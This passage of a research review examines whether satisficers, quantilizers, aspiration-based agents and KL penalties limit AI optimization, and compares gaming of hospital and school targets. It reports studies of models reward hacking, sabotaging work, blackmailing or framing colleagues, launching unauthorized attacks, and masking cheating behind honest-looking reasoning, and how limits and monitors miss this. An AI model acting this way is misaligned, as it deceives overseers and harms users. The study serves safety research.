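One commenter suggested giving the satisficer several goals, since maximizing one might ruin the others. Armstrong replied that two thresholds can be combined into one by measuring how far each goal is above its threshold and requiring the smaller of these margins to be positive on average. This is stricter than the original pair of requirements. If the margins are equally likely to be 3 and −1 or −1 and 3, each averages 1, but the smaller is always −1. Still, if the stricter requirement is achievable, an agent that maximizes the combined measure will meet both thresholds. The commenter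 argued more convincingly that an agent with hundreds of goals would find it harder to neglect whatever the designers had left out.

### What a threshold leaves undecided

Armstrong came to see a different problem as more basic, which is that a threshold doesn't specify what the agent will do. *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015) argues that many destructive plans also meet the threshold. The definition of a satisficer doesn't require it to make the least effort or disturb the world as little as possible, though people imagine it behaving that way. As a commenter put it, if making ten paperclips is acceptable, then so is making ten paperclips and killing everyone, and the agent may do whichever comes up first. Choosing at random among plans above the threshold can also fail, because heavy-tailed errors in the proxy can wipe out any gain in true value.

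Another commenter suggested that a full description of a satisficer must include a measure of how good each option is, a threshold, and the order in which the agent considers options. A well-behaved satisficer would first consider options that take little effort and have few side effects. To adjust the light in a room, it would try the curtains long before it considered launching a satellite to block the sun.

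This would prevent many bizarre plans, but most of the safety now comes from the ordering. An agent that followed the ordering strictly would minimize effort and side effects among the options that reach the threshold. If the measure of side effects missed something important, the agent could choose a plan because of that omission. The commenter preferred an ordering that was only roughly increasing, mainly to keep the computation simple.

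According to Armstrong, a moderate agent should give little help to a maximizer with the same goal, put up little resistance to an agent with the opposite goal, and avoid large impacts for small gains. An ordinary satisficer fails the second condition. It may do very little while its threshold is secure, but if an opponent threatens to push it below the threshold, it may use everything it has to resist.

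### Approving only of one's own design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, described the self-modification problem as a gap between two properties. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of building another agent like itself. It is reflectively stable if it also would not switch to a different design.

According to *Other-izing*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, satisficers are consistent but not stable. Suppose a satisficer approves any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. It will approve a new satisficer that reaches 0.95, but also a maximizer that reaches 0.99. Even if it never rewrites itself completely, it might add a maximizing component to its own reasoning or build one elsewhere. Any safety analysis that assumed it would remain a satisficer would then no longer apply.

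The same rule allows an agent to waste utility for no reason. If one policy has an expected utility of 0.98, the satisficer would also accept following it 97% of the time and doing something worthless the other 3%. Arbital therefore treats finding a better decision rule as an open problem. One candidate is an agent that changes its policy only when the new one has higher expected utility. This avoids deliberate waste, but the agent might still become a maximizer if doing so raises expected utility.

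Taylor's quantilizer offers a partial answer. MIRI says that maximizing can be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. A satisficer considers only whether a plan's expected utility is high enough, and delegating to a maximizer meets that threshold. A quantilizer also considers how likely the plan is under the base distribution, which limits how often it can choose to delegate.

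This works only if delegation to a maximizer is rare in the base distribution. If people hand 5% of such tasks to a powerful optimizer, and those attempts get the highest proxy scores, a 0.05-quantilizer will hand over every such task. The designers also have to recognize delegation. A person who runs a planning program or trains a new model may be starting a strong optimizer without realizing it, and delegation would then look normal in records of ordinary work.

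### Satisficers also tend to keep their options open

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many kinds of agent tend to stay alive and keep their options open, including agents that don't maximize anything. They attribute this to a property called retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its goal makes it favour the first set, swapping some of the values in that goal makes it favour the second.

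They illustrate this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Two of the three outcomes require the player to survive. Suppose the outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible goals. A maximizer picks the outcome worth 10, while a satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the two outcomes worth 10 and 5:

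| Value of dying | Number of goals | Maximizer survives | Satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Average over all six | | 67% | 67% |

Lowering the standard from "best" to "good enough" doesn't change the average. The average is the same for any rule under which the agent always picks an outcome based only on how much the outcomes are worth, because each outcome is equally likely to be chosen across the six goals. If staying alive made 99 outcomes possible and dying only one, the average would be 99%.

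Even an agent that ignored its goal and picked an outcome at random would survive two-thirds of the time. It would still need considerable skill to reach the outcome it picked. Turner and Tadepalli compare picking a random outcome to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to randomly turning the steering wheel.

The theorem also covers quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform over outcomes, because swapping the values of two outcomes then also swaps how likely the agent is to choose them. Other base distributions can break this symmetry. For example, if the base distribution gives the ghost a probability of 90%, a 0.5-quantilizer survives at most 20% of the time, whatever its goal.

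For the same reason, a base distribution in which people rarely seize power can keep a quantilizer from seizing power often. This protection weakens if the designers rerun the agent until it does something useful. Suppose 99% of the plans in the base distribution achieve nothing, 0.9% succeed by gaining power and 0.1% succeed safely, so that 90% of the successful plans involve gaining power.

The theorem counts rearranged goals, but designers don't choose goals by shuffling values at random. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. They call their application of the theory to advanced trained systems partly speculative, and they don't yet see how to extend it to partly observed worlds with infinitely many states. The philosopher David Thorstad examines this theorem and several others in *What power seeking theorems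 do not show* and argues that they don't establish the kind of power-seeking that would threaten humanity.

Surviving in Pac-Man is also very different from taking control away from people. Random choice has the same tendency to keep options open, so the theorem doesn't show that a satisficer has a drive for power. But it gives reason to doubt that satisficing alone would make an agent less likely to keep its options open.

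### Aiming inside a band

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that aim to keep outcomes within a range. For example, people could ask a climate-managing system to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP, instead of asking it to maximize some function of temperature and GDP. The team rejects satisficing because a satisficer still has an objective function in which more is better, which leaves it exposed to Goodhart's law.

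Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, give an algorithm for such agents. In the simplest case the agent has one measure, such as the number of apples it brings home, and a target for its average:

1. Before starting, it calculates the lowest and highest average totals it could get from each state and after each action.
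2. It picks a candidate action, using any criteria the designers like.
3. It gives that action the current target, or the closest target that the action can reach.
4. If the action's target is too low or too high, the agent picks a second action that errs in the other direction. It then chooses between the two at random, with probabilities that make the average right.
5. When it sees the resulting state, it sets a new target at the same relative position between the lowest and highest totals possible from there, and repeats the process.

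Suppose an agent's target is four apples. One shop sells at most three to each customer, and another sells only boxes of five to eight. The agent sets a target of three for the first shop and five for the second, then tosses a coin to decide where to go.

If the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is achievable, the algorithm guarantees that the average total will meet the target, because every step preserves the average. The target can also be a range, or a region defined by several measures, such as ten pieces of fruit in any mixture for at most one euro each. Planning time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, so the method is practical in worlds small enough to list.

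Because the guarantee covers only averages, the agent in the example never brings home exactly four apples. A system controlling the climate could meet a target of one degree of warming by tossing a coin to choose between 10 degrees of cooling and 12 degrees of warming. Designers can discourage this by making the agent prefer actions that make the total less variable. They can also treat the probability of a bad event as a separate measure and cap it, but only if they have thought of that event.

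Aiming for a band also doesn't entirely rule out maximizing. If an agent could make anywhere from zero to a million paperclips, it could reach an average of nine by maximizing with a probability of nine in a million and making none otherwise. It could also build a machine that maximizes the chance of landing inside the band. When there is only one measure, the agent calculates the maximizing policy in its first step, because it needs to know the highest total it could get.

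Much of the safety therefore has to come from the free choice in the second step. Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for this choice, including staying close to a default policy learned from people. Another is to avoid states with a high "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. In a world without chance, this is the natural logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about, so it is 2.3 for a state with ten possible futures and 6.9 for one with a thousand. An agent that prefers low values has a reason not to keep its options open, which counters the tendency that Turner and Tadepalli describe.

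Dima and colleagues recommend using these criteria to make some actions more likely, rather than always taking the highest-scoring action, because strictly optimizing a safety measure could also have unintended consequences. They also consider choosing at random among adequate actions a useful precaution, because a random action is very unlikely to be unusually harmful. That is true only if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones. If most ways of reaching a target involve gaining control over other people, a randomly chosen action will usually involve that too.

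Setting a target range does not fix a faulty measure. A system told to keep a thermometer reading between two values can succeed by moving the thermometer. This kind of causal failure may take very little optimization, so aiming for a moderate reading does not prevent it.

Dima and colleagues haven't tested whether these agents behave more safely than others. Their experiments examine the search for the reference policies that the algorithm needs when there are several measures. In randomly generated worlds, the number of search steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of measures, though they couldn't prove that this holds in general. They also mention preliminary results suggesting that an agent with a single measure could learn the necessary values by reinforcement learning instead of calculating them from a known model.

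Later work in this line has returned to an objective function. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the agent "softly" maximizes a measure of human power, favouring higher-scoring actions without always taking the best one. From an analysis of simple situations and a learning experiment in a small grid world, the paper concludes that such agents might be safer than reward maximizers and still very useful. It also warns that they might manipulate people's beliefs and might sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy them. A follow-up, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), still lists both problems.

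## What do targets and thresholds in human institutions show?

Hospitals, schools and other institutions often have to reach a set level on some measure, with no reward for going beyond it. This limits how much they can gain by gaming the measure, but it makes small distortions near the threshold very valuable. Evidence from England and the United States suggests that thresholds do the least harm when people can reach them honestly without great difficulty.

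The main studies compare a threshold with no target, or with a target that carries weaker sanctions. They don't compare a threshold with an equally strong incentive to do as well as possible, so they show how people respond to thresholds but not how much gaming a threshold avoids.

### How a threshold changes incentives

Suppose an ambulance service answers 100 emergency calls and has to reach 75 of them within eight minutes. It reaches 70 in time and another five in eight and a half minutes. Taking half a minute off those five records would meet the target. If the government judged the service on its average response time instead, the same changes would improve the average by only 1.5 seconds.

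The threshold also limits the gaming. Once 75 records show less than eight minutes, the service has no reason to alter another, whereas a service judged on its average would gain a little from every alteration. But the threshold keeps the number of alterations small only if the service is already close to the target. A service that reached only 40 patients in time would have to alter 35 records to meet it.

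Real effort also concentrates near the target. The service gains nothing by reaching a patient in four minutes instead of seven, or in 12 minutes instead of 20. Bevan and Hood (2006) point out in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that people who beat a target even have an incentive to let their performance slip to it. Cases then pile up just inside the limit, a pattern known as bunching.

### Ambulances and emergency departments

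From 2001, the English National Health Service (NHS) gave its organizations yearly star ratings based on about 50 kinds of targets. The government published the ratings, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs.

One target, set in 1996, was for ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some services still managed only 40%. The target became a key part of the ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70%. The threshold hadn't changed, so the stronger sanctions probably made the difference.

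Some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of responses declines unevenly from one minute to the next, but some services had a sharp spike at eight minutes. Services also disagreed about which calls to count as life-threatening, and the share ranged from less than 10% of emergency calls to more than 50%.

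Another target gave hospital emergency departments four hours to treat patients and then admit them, transfer them or send them home. In 2002, 23% of patients stayed longer than four hours, but by the second quarter of 2004 only 5.3% did. Bevan and Hood describe several ways hospitals gamed this target. Some left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance.

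Patients' reports suggest that the improvement was partly real. The share of surveyed patients who said they had left within four hours rose from 69% to 77% in the two years to 2004–05, though official figures for that year showed 96%.

### Bunching with real benefits

In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) examined how the four-hour target affected patients' health. They analysed 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target for the week was fined about $300 for each patient who stayed more than four hours, more than twice the average payment it received for treating a patient.

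The number of patients leaving spiked sharply just before four hours. The researchers had no systematic records from before the target, so they estimated what the pattern would have been without it. They fitted a smooth curve to stays under 180 minutes or over 400, which the target was unlikely to affect, and used it to estimate the range between. They then compared this estimate with the actual records.

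Among patients in that range, the target shortened stays by 21 minutes on average. It also raised the share admitted to hospital by 4.6 percentage points. The extra admissions produced no measurable increase in inpatient treatment, so hospitals seem to have made many of them just to end the measured wait. Total treatment costs over 30 days rose by about 5%.

Even so, deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14%. Deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waits fell most. They did not fall more on days when the target caused more extra admissions. Shorter waits therefore probably saved lives, while the extra admissions did little for patients' health.

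The estimate assumes that the patients staff hurried through were similar to others who would have waited as long. The two groups were close in age and predicted risk of death, but the hurried patients had slightly worse earlier health records. If they were sicker in other ways too, the true benefit was larger than the estimate.

Bunching alone is therefore poor evidence of cheating. Gruber and colleagues checked the last digits of the recorded times, which should be evenly spread if nobody is adjusting the times, and concluded that staff had probably miscoded less than 1% of records. The ambulance records had a similar spike, but it came largely from altered times. Telling altered times from genuine ones took evidence from outside the target, such as inspections, patient surveys and death records.

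The target also worked because its proxy was directly connected to the true objective. Black (2022) made this argument in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, against a plan by NHS England to abolish the target. Waits much longer than four hours increase deaths among patients who need admission, although critics had called the four-hour figure arbitrary.

Some hospitals had much less to do than others to meet the target. NEJM Clinician summarizes interviews with leaders at nine hospitals. Before the target, the share of patients leaving within four hours ranged from 76% to 95% across these hospitals. Three had always performed well and continued to meet the target, while others struggled.

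New Zealand set a less strict limit. According to the Health Research Council of New Zealand, hospitals there met it mainly by moving patients through more efficiently and investing in new facilities, and admission rates did not change substantially. This fits the idea that a looser limit causes less distortion, but the extra investment may matter as much. The new facilities included short-stay units for observing patients, and moving a patient into one may be another way to stop the clock.

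### Waiting lists and a moving line

England also set maximum waits for planned hospital treatment. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compared England with Scotland, which did not adopt the policy. The policy cut the share of patients waiting more than six months by about 6 to 7 percentage points, according to the Office of Health Economics (2016). A follow-up study found no decline in quality of care, as measured by deaths and readmissions.

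Those measures would miss some serious harms. At one major hospital, managers met the target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. Bevan and Hood report that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. The hospital could have continued this without affecting its death rate.

The University of Bristol's summary, *Do Waiting time targets work?*, reports that shorter hospital waits fell along with long ones, even though a fixed threshold gives hospitals no reason to shorten waits already within the limit. This may have happened because the limit kept getting stricter. The Office of Health Economics' *You Don’t Always Get What You Want* reports that the maximum wait fell from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008. A hospital that expected a stricter limit the next year had a reason to shorten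 waits that already met the current one.

Tightening a threshold whenever people reach it can add up to strong optimization, just as repeatedly resetting the reference model does in training. It can also teach people to hold back. Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a sensible factory director exceeded the plan by 5% but never by 25%.

### Pupils near the pass mark

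In the United States, the No Child Left Behind Act judged schools by whether enough of their pupils reached a "proficient" score. A school got no credit for bringing a weak pupil closer to that score or for improving a pupil who was already above it.

Suppose the pass mark is 60, three pupils are on course to score 30, 55 and 80, and each hour of tutoring adds one point. A teacher with 20 hours can raise the second pupil to 60 in five. The other 15 hours can't change the number of passes, because the weakest pupil would need 30 hours. A teacher who cares only about the pass rate has no reason to help that pupil.

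*Below the bubble* (Booher-Jennings, 2005) found this kind of selection, known as educational triage, at an urban primary school in Texas that was subject to the state's own rating system. Teachers diverted resources to "bubble kids", the pupils they thought were close to passing. According to the newspaper column *TAKS push not so equal*, on Clipfile, these pupils got small-group teaching, sessions with the reading specialist, and tutoring after school and on Saturdays.

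Teachers also changed which pupils counted toward the school's rating by referring some weak pupils for special education, which could exclude them. Pupils who arrived after an October deadline didn't count either. A second column, *Is TAKS approach fair?*, also on Clipfile, quotes a teacher who had given ten such "unaccountables" low priority.

One school can't show how common triage was. Education Next's *Accountability Incentives* describes a much larger study by Matthew Springer, an education researcher, who looked for triage in three years of maths scores from 300,000 pupils in a western state and found none. In schools that had missed the federal target, the weakest pupils gained about 0.20 standard deviations more than expected, roughly twice as much as pupils just below the line.

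But in schools that had met the target, the stronger pupils lost ground. Those schools may have seen little reason to push pupils who were certain to pass, although the study doesn't establish the cause.

Other research did find triage, but only in some schools. Education Week (2012) reports a study in which pupils near the line gained no more than others at schools that had met the federal target. Triage was strongest in the lowest-performing schools. After the state raised its standards, the weakest pupils there were much less likely to improve than those near the line.

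The disagreement may partly reflect how hard the threshold was to reach. In Springer's state, between 53% and 90% of pupils were already proficient in maths, depending on the grade and year. The state was also unusually rural, with small schools, and those differences could explain the result instead. Still, a school close to its target can help all its pupils, while one far below it has a stronger reason to focus on those who will raise its pass rate fastest.

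### Tolerances and multiple measures

Designers can soften a threshold by allowing some misses. The four-hour target first covered 98% of patients and later 95%, which left room for a few who needed longer. Hospital managers, doctors and regulators interviewed by Gruber and colleagues suggested that this tolerance made little difference, because hospitals still tried to get as many patients as possible out within four hours.

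When a target allows some failures, institutions can also choose who is affected by them. The ambulance target allowed a quarter of urgent calls to take longer than eight minutes. Bevan and Hood report strong allegations that some services met the target by moving depots from rural areas to towns. A service that did this could reach the required 75% while consistently arriving late for people in the countryside.

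Adding measures may not help if they leave out something important. The star ratings combined dozens of indicators, but one study found no relationship between a hospital's rating and the quality of its adult critical care. A top-rated hospital could still have a dangerously bad clinical service.

C-SAIL, an American education research centre, recommends scoring schools on an index with as many performance categories as possible and giving more weight to pupils' growth than to their current level. In the tutoring example, extra lines at 40 and 90 would give the teacher a reason to spend ten hours on the weakest pupil. Adding lines reduces neglect, but it also weakens the limit on optimization, because the index becomes more like an average score. With a line at every point, each hour of tutoring would count equally, and the school would again gain from pushing scores as high as possible.

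### What carries over to designed agents

A threshold creates the same incentive for any agent that chooses actions for their reward. A coding agent rewarded only when every test passes gains nothing by improving code that already passes, but it gets the full reward for a shortcut that makes the last failing test pass. The shortcut offers little advantage if an honest solution is easy to find, but it may be the only way to get any reward if the task is beyond the agent's ability.

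Gaming can also spread, both in institutions and in reinforcement learning. Bevan and Hood argue that honest organizations start gaming a target when they learn that they lose out by not doing so. Reinforcement learning can make gaming more common without any such reasoning, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward.

Other parts of the evidence depend on human motives. Work is tiring, so people have a reason to stop once they have done enough. A satisficing agent has no such reason unless its designers penalize effort.

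Many people working to a target also care about the true objective. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital that twice reported its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and suspended the programme on its own initiative. Doctors under the four-hour target still wanted their patients to live, which limited how far they would distort care to meet it. An agent that cared only about the threshold would have no such restraint, so the fall in deaths is weak evidence that giving it a similar target would be safe.

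To reduce gaming, Bevan and Hood recommend auditing the data, making random visits and keeping some details of the measurement secret until afterwards. Random checks could also work on a designed agent, provided it can't tell when they are happening. But inspectors in American and Australian nursing homes also rarely complete a visit without a useful tip-off from staff, and an agent that works alone has no colleagues who could report it.

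## Can mild training produce a system that optimizes strongly?

A limit on training restricts how developers build a system, but not how hard the finished system pursues its goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) warns that the safety properties of a training process may not carry over to the system it produces.

### Training and the learned optimizer

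Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights, but the resulting network may or may not be one. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, because its designer did the searching. Evolution, however, produced humans, who make plans for their own goals and sometimes choose not to have children. A trained network that plans in this way is a learned optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a "mesa-optimizer."

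The paper includes a toy model of how optimization divides between the two levels. Suppose training applies P bits of optimization across N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different solution. It can spend f(x) bits on producing a system that does x bits of searching for itself in every situation, and use the rest to tune the system's behaviour in advance. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

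bits in total, and training favours the x that makes this largest. More varied situations favour more search, because the system can direct all of its own search at the situation it is in, while training has to spread its tuning across all of them.

The formula also has a consequence for early stopping. The best x doesn't depend on P, provided that P is large enough to pay for it. For example, if N is 100 and f(x) is x², the split is:

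| Training (bits) | Tuning per situation | Search by the trained system |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 75 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 50 |
| 2,500 | 0 | 50 |
| 900 | 0 | 30 |

Halving the training from 10,000 bits removes two-thirds of the tuning and none of the search.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model relies on many questionable assumptions. Real training changes a network in small steps, so the network may learn simple habits long before it develops a working search, in which case stopping early would help. This is less reassuring for today's language models, which can already plan to some extent before reinforcement learning begins.

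### Planning that the base model already has

If a pretrained model can already plan well, further training only has to direct that ability toward a goal. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked to look, though some models found a few exploits only after fine-tuning.

KL divergence measures how unusual a behaviour is, not how much planning goes into it. Suppose a base model pursues some goal relentlessly in one conversation in 1,000. Making it do so every time requires a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats per conversation, however capable the planning is. A KL penalty prevents this only if it outweighs the extra reward. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks whole conversations can make the behaviour at most ten times as common, which limits it to 1% of conversations. Early stopping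 may come too late if the model needs only a small change.

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful legal advice gave misaligned answers to 25.3% of general questions, compared with 2.2% when the training included a KL penalty.

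The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. On a task that swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but with the penalty the model never got above 1%. The penalized model did learn to answer questions in Faroese, a language with few speakers, so the penalty doesn't block everything unfamiliar.

The protection may also disappear once the penalty is removed. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that a KL penalty confined a model's misalignment to the subject it was trained on, but that the model became generally misaligned when training continued without the penalty. A developer who releases a model for others to fine-tune can't assume that they will keep the penalty.

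A KL penalty can also preserve bad behavior that the base model already has. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training made exploits less common than in the base model. A strong KL penalty removed this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers told a model about three ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents added to its training text. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in some of the company's real coding environments, where the cheats worked. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) reports that the model became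 misaligned on all of the Anthropic study's evaluations. For example, it cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged work it was given, although the training had rewarded only passing the tests.

Later replications varied the training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave a 70-billion-parameter model 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and described the available cheats in its prompt. Training lasted 24 steps, with four problems in each. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was cheating almost every time by the end. Misalignment rose as cheating began, including in tests where the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague, but it didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

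In other runs, the prompt said that cheating was acceptable. Those models also learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that hadn't learned to cheat. The number of training steps was the same, so a cap on steps would have applied equally to both cases.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tested KL penalties on four open models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. Each model learned to cheat under most of the penalty strengths tried. The smallest model's average misalignment rate was 4.0% with no penalty and 4.3% with the strongest penalty in that comparison, and it framed a colleague in 18% of trials either way. In separate runs with a 32-billion-parameter model, the rate was 8.6% with no penalty and 4.4% with a penalty five times as strong as the strongest in the first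 comparison. The study had few runs and its results varied between models, so it doesn't settle how much the penalty helps.

Unexpectedly, models trained with the KL penalty more often wrote reasoning about solving the problem honestly and then cheated. A limit on average divergence could encourage this, because a model can stay within the limit by keeping its long written reasoning close to the base model's and diverging mostly in the few words that carry out the exploit. Golechha and colleagues saw the pattern in only a few runs and don't claim to have established the cause. If the pattern is general, a KL penalty could make strong optimization harder to notice without preventing it.

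### Behaviour that appears only in new situations

Training can also give a system a goal that matches the intended one only in the situations it encountered in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. As long as the coin stays there, neither the agent's reward nor its distance from the base policy reveals the mistake.

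A KL penalty averages the model's divergence from the base model over the prompts that come up in training. If a certain kind of prompt makes up one in 10,000 of these, and the divergence on it is 10 nats, it adds only 0.001 nats to the average, and a kind of prompt that never comes up adds nothing.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how much an average can hide. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it general questions. With up to 90% insecure code in the mixture, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt also asked for the answer in the form of a Python string, which resembled the code examples, the rates were much higher:

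| Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

Using far less of the harmful data barely lowered the rate. In a related experiment, up to 10,000 further examples of good behaviour didn't remove the problem either. A developer who used the ordinary questions to decide when to stop training would have seen no reason to stop.

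These tests measure misaligned answers, not how hard a system pursues a goal. An experiment by Anthropic researchers comes closer to measuring the latter. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 of the company's environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulations, the trained model carried out long sequences of unauthorized attacks to get a high score, which its starting checkpoint never did. It appeared aligned in evaluations with no clear grader and no way to gain reward by misbehaving. This was a large training run, so the comparison with the starting checkpoint suggests that the amount of training matters, but it doesn't identify a safe amount.

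A limit has to apply in the situations the system meets in use to catch this kind of behaviour. Developers could run the base model alongside the trained one and limit how far the two diverge on each live input, as Cohen and colleagues did with their fixed KL budget. An agent that quantilizes each time it makes a decision also keeps its cap in new situations, but a network trained to imitate a quantilizer doesn't, because training fixes its behaviour only in situations the examples covered. Both the divergence limit and quantilizing at each decision still depend on the base model behaving safely in the new situation.

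### Optimizing within a conversation

A model can start to exploit a score after training has ended. In 2024, Pan and colleagues described in-context reward hacking, in which a model repeatedly revises its work in response to feedback and drifts towards whatever the feedback rewards. The model's weights don't change, and no outside program has to choose among its outputs, as one does in best-of-n.

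A model might write a post for a company, see how many people responded, and rewrite it to get more responses. After several rounds, the post may be much more inflammatory than anything the company wanted. *COBALT* (2026) tested a programming version of this process, in which models revised their code in response to incorrect test cases. The models couldn't alter the tests, but even recent models often changed their code to satisfy the incorrect ones.

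A KL penalty in training doesn't measure this drift. If the deployed model is the base distribution, every revision has zero divergence, because the model is writing what it ordinarily would in that context. Applying the penalty to the whole conversation doesn't help if the comparison is with the same model receiving the same feedback, since that divergence is also zero.

The limit needs a base distribution produced without the feedback loop, such as the model's first drafts. Suppose the loop produces highly inflammatory posts half the time, but only one first draft in 1,000 is as inflammatory. The KL divergence of the final posts from the first drafts is then at least 2.8 nats, so a KL limit would register the drift, and a quantilizer choosing among first drafts would rarely produce such a post. However, this also restricts useful revisions. A simple counterpart to early stopping here is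 to limit the number of rounds of feedback.

Wahi notes that a divergence measure can cover a full trajectory of interactions instead of a single response, but only if the environment and the available actions stay the same. Giving a model access to a file system may take only one line in a prompt, but it changes what every later action can do, so a limit set before that change would no longer reflect the risk.

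### The case that current models remain mild

Yudelson and Ivanov provide the best evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning produces relentless optimizers. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on varied exploitable programming tasks, without a KL penalty and without telling the models about the exploits beforehand. Both models learned to cheat, but their scores on Anthropic's misalignment tests stayed near zero, except on one test, which Kimi K2.5 had also sometimes failed before training.

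The models also often stopped after trying the first exploit they came up with, although on one unfamiliar task cheating increased steadily as training went on. Yudelson and Ivanov think training taught the models a collection of tricks and a slight preference for using them, not a general drive for reward. They can't rule out that longer or better-tuned training would have produced such a drive, and a small penalty on length may have discouraged persistence.

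A system without stable, long-term goals is less likely to make a long-term plan to take control, but it can still push too hard on a single task. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that their model tried to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current task, yet it would do serious harm to complete that task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) likewise found that models had pursued assigned tasks recklessly, with no evidence of goals beyond those tasks.

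Developers can also train directly for mild behaviour instead of hoping that mild training will produce it. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, has proposed training planners to be soft. Hubinger and colleagues suggest penalizing the time a trained system takes to compute its answer, which would favour systems that use simple rules over systems that search. They expect penalizing the length of the system's description to have the opposite effect, because a general search procedure can encode complicated behaviour compactly.

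Rewarding good behaviour can work better than limiting distance. When Kaczér and colleagues mixed in carefully chosen safe data equal to 5% of the training set, misaligned answers after the legal training fell from 25.3% to 0.8%. The model could still learn the swapped arithmetic symbols, which it couldn't do with the KL penalty. But they measured misalignment with general questions, and Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in good examples can remove misalignment from answers to such questions while leaving it in answers to prompts that resemble the harmful data.

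## Can the tasks that matter be done with limited optimization?

People expect much of advanced AI's value to come from solutions nobody would have found without it. A limit that keeps a system close to what people already do makes such solutions unlikely. In MIRI's example, a quantilizer trying to cure cancer will rarely lower cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness, because that strategy is improbable under its base distribution. But a real cure that no researcher would have thought of may be just as improbable, so the quantilizer will rarely find it either. MIRI accepts that avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces "both the benefits and the risks" of AI systems smarter than humans.

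### The ratio of success to catastrophe

Suppose an attempt drawn from the base distribution succeeds with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability c. A quantilizer can make either outcome at most 1/q times as likely, so its chance of success is at most s/q. To succeed almost every time, it needs a q of about s. Its chance of causing a catastrophe can then be as high as

c/s.

If the base distribution causes a catastrophe once in a million attempts, the guarantee depends on the success rate as follows:

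| Success rate of the base distribution | q needed for reliable success | Highest chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | No guarantee |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000000001 | No guarantee |

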